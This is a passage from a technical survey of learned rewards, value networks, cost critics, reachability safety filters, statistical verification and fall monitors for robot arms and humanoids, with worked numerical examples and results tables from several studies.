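$J_{\text{hand}}$ is the policy's return under the hand-written reward. $A$ is the advantage, the amount by which an action's Q-value exceeds the policy's average Q-value in that state. The distance $d$ is zero when the same actions are better than average under both rewards. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on $d$, and it starts high and falls during training.

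A reward learned this way can speed up training without adding a new goal. In the earlier example, the lunge has a higher immediate reward than the moderate step but a lower return. If the policy takes the step 80% of the time, the step's advantage is 0.14 and the lunge's is −0.57. A reward network that learns these advantages can penalize the lunge immediately, before the robot falls, so training relies less on later rewards.

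The same design limits what the network can correct. Lu and colleagues derive a gradient whose update raises the learned advantage of actions that already have a positive advantage under the hand-written reward. The distance term has a similar effect. If the hand-written reward favours a flawed gait, the learned one will probably favour it too. Their test of different starting values for $\lambda$ also suggests that much of the early progress comes from the hand-written reward. After 1,000 training steps, the reward reached 103.6 with a starting value of 20, but only 47.1 with a starting value of 5. The best rewards were almost the same, at 123.6 and 124.0.

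Lu and colleagues trained the G1 on flat ground in 4,096 parallel simulations and compared the resulting policy with one trained by PPO on a hand-written reward. After 1,000 training iterations, the policy with the learned reward could step forwards, while the other still struggled to stay balanced. The final policy with the learned reward used about 12% less energy than the other, according to two estimates based on joint torques. On four simpler simulated bodies, policies also learned faster with this method than with the standard rewards or two other reward-learning methods, under both PPO and soft actor-critic.

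The physical G1 walked on a rubber surface, over scattered rubbish and over soft pads without falling in 90% of trials. Lu and colleagues attribute the failures to hardware limitations, but they don't state how many trials they ran. If the robot succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it succeeded in 90 of 100, the range would be 82% to 95%. They give no success rate for the hand-written reward on the physical robot, so we can't tell whether learning the reward made the controller more reliable.

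They did not run a relearning test. The policy kept walking when they moved it from one simulator to another, and they take this as confirmation that the learned reward captures something transferable. But they moved only the policy, which no longer needs a reward once trained. Because the reward network was updated alongside a single policy, it might fail to train a new one, as the rewards of McKinney and colleagues often did on HalfCheetah.

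### Success classifiers and value networks on physical arms

Learned rewards and values have more support from physical experiments on robot arms, which have fewer joints. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, the system in which the PACT researchers later measured overestimated values. For each task, HIL-SERL uses a classifier trained on camera images to recognise success. The reward is 1 when the classifier classifies the task as complete and 0 otherwise.

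An off-policy critic then learns to predict this reward. Discounting gives an earlier success a higher value, so training favors policies that work quickly. Half of each training batch comes from the robot's own experience and half from a store of human demonstrations, which usually starts with 20 to 30. A person can take over the arm during training to correct a mistake. The policy typically controls the gripper's movement rather than individual joints, using six numbers per arm plus a separate command for the gripper itself.

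Luo and colleagues trained one or two robot arms to assemble computer parts, fit a timing belt, flip an object in a pan and knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Most policies succeeded almost every time after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, the policies succeeded about twice as often as those trained by imitation on the same amount of human data, and completed the tasks 1.8 times as fast.

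A classifier that is accurate on single images can still reward many failed attempts, because it classifies many images in each attempt. If it wrongly reports success in 1% of images and the errors are independent, a failed attempt with 100 images would earn the reward 63% of the time. Real errors are correlated from one image to the next, which lowers this share, but a policy can learn to return to a pose that the classifier mislabels as success. In HIL-SERL, an operator watches and can intervene, and the demonstrations keep supplying examples of real success. These safeguards would be harder to provide for a humanoid that trains in thousands of simulations at once.

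HIL-SERL trains its classifier before the policy starts to learn, so it also resembles a relearning test on arms, with demonstrations and human corrections to help the new policy. A successor, *ReF-HIL* (2026), uses the actions people choose when they intervene to shape the critic. Its experiments also use a single arm with a gripper.

In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) learned the value but not the reward. They work at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, which builds large policies that take in camera images and text and output movements. People judge whether each attempt succeeded. The reward is −1 for each step, with a large additional penalty if the attempt fails, so the value network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.

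Suppose the network predicts 3,000 remaining steps while a robot folds a shirt. If it predicts 2,900 after another 50 steps, the robot has saved 50 steps, so its actions have an advantage of 50. If the robot instead drops the shirt during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 3,500, the advantage is −550. The training program labels each recorded action as positive or negative by comparing its advantage with a threshold for the task, but it labels all human corrections as positive. The policy learns from all of the data with these labels as an extra input, which is set to positive when the policy runs on the robot.

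This method, called RECAP, gives the policy less opportunity to exploit errors in the value network than an ordinary actor-critic method does. The policy imitates recorded actions instead of following the gradient of the predicted value, so an error can mislabel an action in the data but can't directly push the policy towards an action that no robot or person has tried. The value network also learns from complete recorded returns, without bootstrapping. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is less optimal than an off-policy critic's, but they found it simple and highly reliable.

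The test robot has two arms with six joints each and two grippers, so it takes 14 commands. Two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50%. Box assembly used 600 independent attempts and 360 corrected ones in each round. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice its starting level after the second. On making espresso and a harder laundry task, the full method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations for the task.

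These are some of the strongest hardware results for a learned value function, but they depend on human labels for every attempt, so they are not evidence that a reward model could replace those labels.

### Learned rewards, many actuators and hardware together

| System | What was learned | Commands per step | New policy trained on a frozen reward | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle-driven walking (Geiß and colleagues) | Neural reward | 92 | No | No |
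| MoVLR (Soedarmadji and colleagues) | Reward code | Up to 700 | Bottle pouring only | No |
| Robot hands (Singh and colleagues) | Reference motion | 19 to 27, if every joint is commanded | Yes, with a hand-written task term | No |
| G1 walking (Lu and colleagues) | Neural reward based on a hand-written one | 29 | No | Yes |
| HIL-SERL (Luo and colleagues) | Success classifier and critic | About 7 per arm | Yes, with human help | Yes |
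| RECAP (Amin and colleagues) | Value network | 14 | Not applicable, people supply the reward | Yes |

Of the projects covered here, only the G1 project combines a learned reward, more than 20 actuators and a physical robot. Others probably exist, because researchers have also applied adversarial motion rewards to robot locomotion. The G1 project tested only one walking controller on three surfaces, in an unknown number of trials, and its reward was learned from a hand-written formula.

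## Neural networks that estimate safety

A controller trained with a penalty for falling can still learn to fall if the rest of the reward outweighs the penalty. Some projects therefore estimate safety with a separate network. Constrained reinforcement learning trains a second critic, called a cost critic, to predict future violations of a rule, and reachability methods train a network to predict whether the robot can still avoid failure. A hand-written formula usually defines what counts as unsafe, so the network only has to predict unsafe outcomes. The measurements of cost critics below come from simple simulated bodies, and those of safety filters come mostly from a physical robot hand and simulated humanoids.

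### Cost critics and multipliers

In constrained reinforcement learning, every step produces a cost as well as a reward, such as 1 when the robot enters a forbidden area and 0 otherwise. The designers set a limit $d$, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return whose expected total cost $J_C$ does not exceed $d$. A cost critic $Q_C$ learns to predict future costs in the way an ordinary critic learns to predict returns. In many methods the actor then maximises

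$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\,Q_C(s,a)$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of a unit of cost. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while $J_C$ is above $d$ and lowers it while $J_C$ is below. This saves the designers from choosing a penalty by hand, but Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, describe the resulting optimisation as unstable, because the policy and the multiplier keep reacting to each other.

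Suppose a fast stride has a return of 10 and a true cost of 4, while a moderate stride has a return of 8 and a cost of 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the fast stride scores 6 and the moderate one 7. If the cost critic predicts only 2 for the fast stride, its score rises to 8 and the actor chooses it. If the critic predicts 6 instead, the actor still chooses the moderate stride. The actor therefore favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates, just as it favours actions whose return an ordinary critic overestimates. Taking the lower of two critics' predictions is the usual protection against overestimated returns, but it would make this problem worse for costs, where the higher prediction is the cautious choice.

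Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured the bias in cost estimates from two established methods. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each policy update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit, and PID Lagrangian adjusts the Lagrange multiplier with a feedback controller. The researchers compared the critics' predictions with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both methods consistently and significantly underestimated costs during training.

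MICE corrects a critic that underestimates cost by storing recently visited unsafe states and adding an extra cost to states that resemble them. It reduces the extra cost when predictions exceed the measured costs. The tests were simulations of vehicles navigating around hazards and runners with a speed limit, all with a cost limit of 25. On HalfCheetah, PID Lagrangian earned a higher return than MICE but exceeded the cost limit, while MICE stayed within it throughout training on all four running tasks. Replacing the extra cost with the same constant for every state lowered returns, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

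The size of a predicted cost also matters more than the size of a predicted return. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that errors in a reward critic do no harm if the actions keep their order, whereas an underestimated cost can make a policy unsafe. If a critic underestimates every cost by 5, a policy with a true cost of 30 appears to meet a limit of 25. An algorithm that adjusts the multiplier using measured costs would detect this uniform error, but it could still choose actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The paper's method trains several cost critics and compares the limit with their mean prediction plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Predictions of 20, 22 and 30 have a mean of 24, which meets the limit of 25, but adding one standard deviation gives 28.3, which exceeds it.

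Even with perfect predictions, a limit on expected cost can permit rare catastrophes, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Turning Safety into Competence*. A robot that has no violations in 97.5% of episodes but violates the safety rule at all 1,000 steps of the rest has an average cost of 25 per episode. A policy can also stay within its limit against the opponents or disturbances it faced in training but exceed it against new ones.

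### Predicting whether the robot can still avoid failure

Reachability methods estimate how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from now on. The designers define a margin $l(s)$, which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failed ones. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot hand that must not drop an object, and defines the margin as 0.3 metres minus the distance between the object and the hand. The margin is 0.2 when the object is 10 cm away and −0.2 when it is 50 cm away, by which point it has fallen.

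A safety value $V(s)$ predicts the smallest margin on the best possible future path. Unlike a return, it does not add anything up, because a thousand safe steps cannot compensate for one fall. The usual training target is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,l(s) + \gamma\,\min\!\Big(l(s),\; \max_a V(s')\Big)$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the discounted form to Fisac and colleagues, who introduced it in 2019 so that the value could be learned by bootstrapping.

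Suppose a leaning humanoid currently has a margin of 0.3, and the best available command leads to a state with a value of −0.1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × (−0.1), or −0.096. The robot hasn't fallen yet, but the negative value means that no command can prevent a fall. If the best command instead led to a value of 0.2, the target would be 0.201.

Discounting also makes a distant failure look avoidable. Suppose the margin stays at 0.3 until an unavoidable fall, when it becomes −0.1. The correct value is −0.1 all along, but $n$ steps before the fall the formula gives

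$$V = 0.3 - 0.4\,\gamma^n$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is positive from 29 steps before the fall, so a controller running at 50 steps per second would classify the robot as safe until about 0.6 seconds before it fell. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the limit is 5.8 seconds. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore calls the discounted value a good approximation rather than an exact solution. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different update that keeps the exact boundary between safe and unsafe states.

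An actor approximates the maximum in the target but, as in ordinary actor-critic training, it also finds actions that the network overrates. Zhang and colleagues train a humanoid with the actor kept close to recorded actions to reduce errors on unfamiliar actions.

### How a filter overrides commands

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. At each control step it receives the policy's command, checks it with the safety critic, and passes on either that command or a safer one. Three designs differ in how they choose the replacement:

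- A switching filter accepts every command until the critic predicts a failure, then hands control to a fallback policy trained only for safety.
- A smooth filter requires the command's predicted margin to be at least a fraction $\beta$ of the margin that the fallback command would give. If the fallback offers 0.20 and $\beta$ is 0.9, a command with a predicted margin of 0.05 fails the test, although a switching filter would accept it. The filter then searches between the two commands for the smallest change that reaches 0.18.
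- A residual filter is a network that outputs a correction directly, so it needs no search while the robot moves.

The smooth design takes its condition from control barrier functions, which limit how fast a robot may approach the edge of a safe region. *CBF-RL* (2025) explains that a classical filter of this kind solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the closest permitted command. The filter needs a model of the robot's dynamics. *SHIELD* (2025) describes an accurate model as unavailable for complex humanoids in unstructured surroundings, so its safety layer adjusts the reference command given to the walking controller instead of the joint commands.

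Chuang and colleagues use a residual filter on a LEAP hand with 16 motorised joints. It trains after the task policy, whose weights stay fixed, and receives a reward at every step until the object falls:

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + w\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2/16}$$

Here $\delta$ is the correction to the 16 commands and $w$ sets how heavily corrections are penalized. With $w = 0.5$, changing every command by 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1 reduces the reward from 1 to 0.98. The filter takes $w$ as an input, so operators can change how strongly it intervenes without retraining it.

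They compared the designs on a simulated rubber duck that the hand had to move through 50 target positions in a row.

| Filter | Targets reached | Targets on which the hand dropped the duck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% |
| Residual | 91.3% | 4.5% |
| Smooth, with similar drop rate | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| Switching | 79.3% | 8.2% |

Many drops followed a barely visible change in finger motion during a grasp that looked stable. Chuang and colleagues suggest that this favours a filter that corrects every command slightly over one that has to predict when danger will arise. They compared the filters on one object and implemented the competing ones themselves.

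Training order affects whether a policy can learn to exploit the filter's mistakes. The hand's policy cannot, because its training ended before the filter existed. Zhang and colleagues train the policy with the filter in place, so it learns to earn reward despite the corrections. They prove that a perfect filter does not reduce the return below that of the best safe policy. With an imperfect filter, the policy could learn to seek out states that the safety critic overrates, but their critic keeps learning from the resulting data. Wu and colleagues first train the filter against a simulated adversary that tries to make the robot fail, and then train the policy with the finished filter. Any errors in that filter would remain, but the policy immediately loses their competitive game if it violates a safety rule, so its own training also discourages failure.

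### Tests on physical robots

Chuang and colleagues tested the physical hand with four objects in six wrist orientations, using 1,200 targets for each row of the table. They located the object with either motion capture or a depth camera on the wrist.

| Sensing | Filter | Targets reached | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | No | 95.2% | 16 |
| Motion capture | Yes | 91.5% | 4 |
| Depth camera | No | 71.8% | 88 |
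| Depth camera | Yes | 66.7% | 46 |

With motion capture, the time between drops increased from about 12 minutes of operation to 50. If the filter had no effect and drops were independent, a split as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1% of the time. With the camera, 40 of the 46 remaining drops involved a wineglass, whose position the camera policy often misjudged. For the other three objects, the number of drops decreased from 37 to 6.

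The filter did not help with every task. When the arm swung the hand around, the object stayed in the hand in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and 32 without it, but the filter sometimes stopped a lightbulb from turning as instructed. When the task was to pick up a rubber duck and set it upright, success fell from 7 of 10 trials without the filter to 3 with it. Picking up objects was very different from what the filter was trained on.

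Zhang and colleagues trained a filter for a simulated 29-joint humanoid that must keep its body away from a person. With the filter, the robot was safe in 99.95% of cases while walking and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. When a strong push made a fall unavoidable, the robot learned to fall away from the person, because the filter chooses the least harmful command it can find when none is safe. Their runs of the policies on a physical Unitree G1 were qualitative demonstrations, so the 99.95% applies only to the simulator.

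In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), how well a Unitree Go2 quadruped jumped a gap depended on how its safety filter defined safety. In 1,000 simulated episodes per filter, a filter that only avoided failure rarely let the robot cross, and one that required it to reach the far side often let it fall on landing. A filter that also required it to remain safe afterwards succeeded much more often, and the physical robot crossed and landed safely. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) tested whether a Go2 could avoid a small drone that turned unexpectedly towards it. The robot hit the drone when using a reachability filter but avoided it in the same situation when using the paper's own barrier filter. Both filters represented the quadruped as a simple vehicle with a position and a heading, so this test did not assess whole-body safety.

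Wu and colleagues had a Go2 robot play a touchdown game against a person. In one attack, a robot trained with CPO collided with its opponent. A defending robot, whose training simply ended each episode at a failure, fell over while chasing the person. These failures illustrate how hard it is to meet a safety limit when an opponent behaves in ways that were absent from training.

### What statistical verification guarantees

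Classical reachability analysis computes the safety value on a grid over all states, which becomes impractical beyond about five dimensions. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network trained to satisfy the same equation. A network can be wrong anywhere, so Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, check its supposedly safe region by sampling. They draw $N$ independent states from the region, simulate the learned safety controller from each, and count the $k$ runs that fail. With confidence $1-\beta$, the unsafe share of the region is then at most $\epsilon$, where

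$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta$$

If none of 3,000 samples fails, the condition reduces to $(1-\epsilon)^{3000} \le \beta$. For 99.9% confidence, $\beta$ is 0.001 and $\epsilon$ is 0.23%. One failure would raise $\epsilon$ to 0.31%. Showing that fewer than one state in a million is unsafe, at the same confidence level, would take about 6.9 million samples without a failure.

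Lin and Bansal's largest example has nine dimensions, the positions and headings of three cars that must not collide. In one test, 731 of about 3.7 million samples failed. They also verified a rocket landing with six dimensions. When they added no-go zones to the landing problem, the original network gave no region that met their standard of 99.99% safety. After they retrained it on simulated outcomes, it gave a sizeable region that did.

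The formula does not contain the number of dimensions, so the same test could in principle cover a humanoid, but suitable states are hard to sample. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that placing a humanoid in an arbitrary state often makes bodies overlap, which corrupts the simulation. They instead collect states by letting the robot move and pushing it. Successive states from one run are not independent, so the 3,000 steps in a minute of walking at 50 steps per second do not count as 3,000 independent samples.

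The guarantee applies only to states drawn in the same way as the samples. If 0.1% of a region is unsafe, there is a 5% chance that 3,000 samples miss the unsafe part entirely. Even a correct bound does not limit how often an optimised policy visits the unsafe states, just as a reward model's low average error on recordings does not limit how often a policy visits states where the model is wrong. The bound also applies only to the simulator, and the physical robot may fail from states that are safe in simulation.

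### Warnings while the robot runs

A monitor can warn of danger when it predicts failure or when it has too little information to make a reliable prediction. Disagreement between several value networks is one sign of the latter. If three networks predict safety margins of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, their average is positive, but their standard deviation is 0.24, so a monitor that raises an alarm when the standard deviation exceeds 0.1 would do so here. It would not detect a mistake that all three networks shared.

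On small simulated systems, Feng and colleagues compared such an ensemble with a method that needs less computation. This method trains a second network to copy the value network's output on the training data, and treats a gap between the two outputs as a sign of an unfamiliar state. It matched or outperformed the ensemble of three, so they used it for a 29-joint G1 robot whose state they describe with 69 numbers. Their monitor predicts whether a balancing policy could return the robot to standing within three seconds. If it predicts failure or its uncertainty is too high, the balancing policy takes over from the walking policy.

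During the monitor's training, another policy pushed the simulated robot into unfamiliar states from which it might still recover. With this training, the monitor recognised 89% of recoverable states after hard pushes, compared with 67% without it. The researchers then ran 4,096 simulated walking trials for each push duration, with both a normal walking policy and one degraded by noisy or missing sensor readings.

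| Walking policy | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Trials with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1 s | 0.6% | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Normal | 0.3 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | No push | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded | 0.3 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

The monitor gave no false alarms for the normal policy when nobody pushed the robot, and it predicted every fall. After the hardest pushes, a confident prediction came on average 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. Yet the balancing policy prevented only about a quarter of those falls, so preventing falls also requires an effective response to the warning. With the degraded policy, the balancing policy took over in almost every trial, so much of the improvement probably came from the balancing policy itself rather than the monitor's predictions. The researchers acknowledge that they have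 not calibrated the predictions, and their physical test was qualitative.

Sensor noise on a real robot can change which predictions work best. *λ-Reachability* (2026) applied safety values learned in simulation to recordings of a physical G1 as people pushed it or threw balls at it. Values trained to look many steps ahead lost much of their advantage for the pushes, which the robot could sense only through its own noisy measurements. They still worked well for the balls, which followed smooth paths tracked by motion capture.

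Some warning methods do not need a value network. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes monitors for learned manipulation policies that detect inconsistent behaviour over time and use a vision-language model to detect when a task stops progressing. These monitors do not require recordings of failures.

### Limits on torque, speed and contact

Engineers can also restrict commands with fixed rules. On the LEAP hand, the joint targets can move by at most 0.09 radians per control step, or 1.8 radians per second, and must stay within 0.3 radians of the measured angles. Chuang and colleagues found the speed limit essential. The filter's corrections pass through the same rules, so a mistake by the learned network cannot push a joint target past these limits. The 0.3-radian rule would limit the torque at the G1's resting knee to about 30 newton-metres at the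 stiffness given earlier. A contact limit stops or softens a movement once the measured force exceeds a threshold.

Such limits need no training data, apply to any policy, and are easy to check. But they depend only on the present command or measurement. A humanoid can be bound to fall even while all its joints move slowly and its motors produce little torque. If its centre of mass is 0.7 metres above the ground and drifts forwards at 0.6 m/s, a foot must push on the ground about 16 cm ahead to stop it, according to a simple pendulum model. A robot whose feet reach only 10 cm ahead has to take a step, but neither a torque limit nor a speed limit can trigger one. A contact sensor may register the problem only when the robot hits the floor. Switching off the motors at a limit is often safe for an arm on a table, but it would make a standing humanoid collapse.
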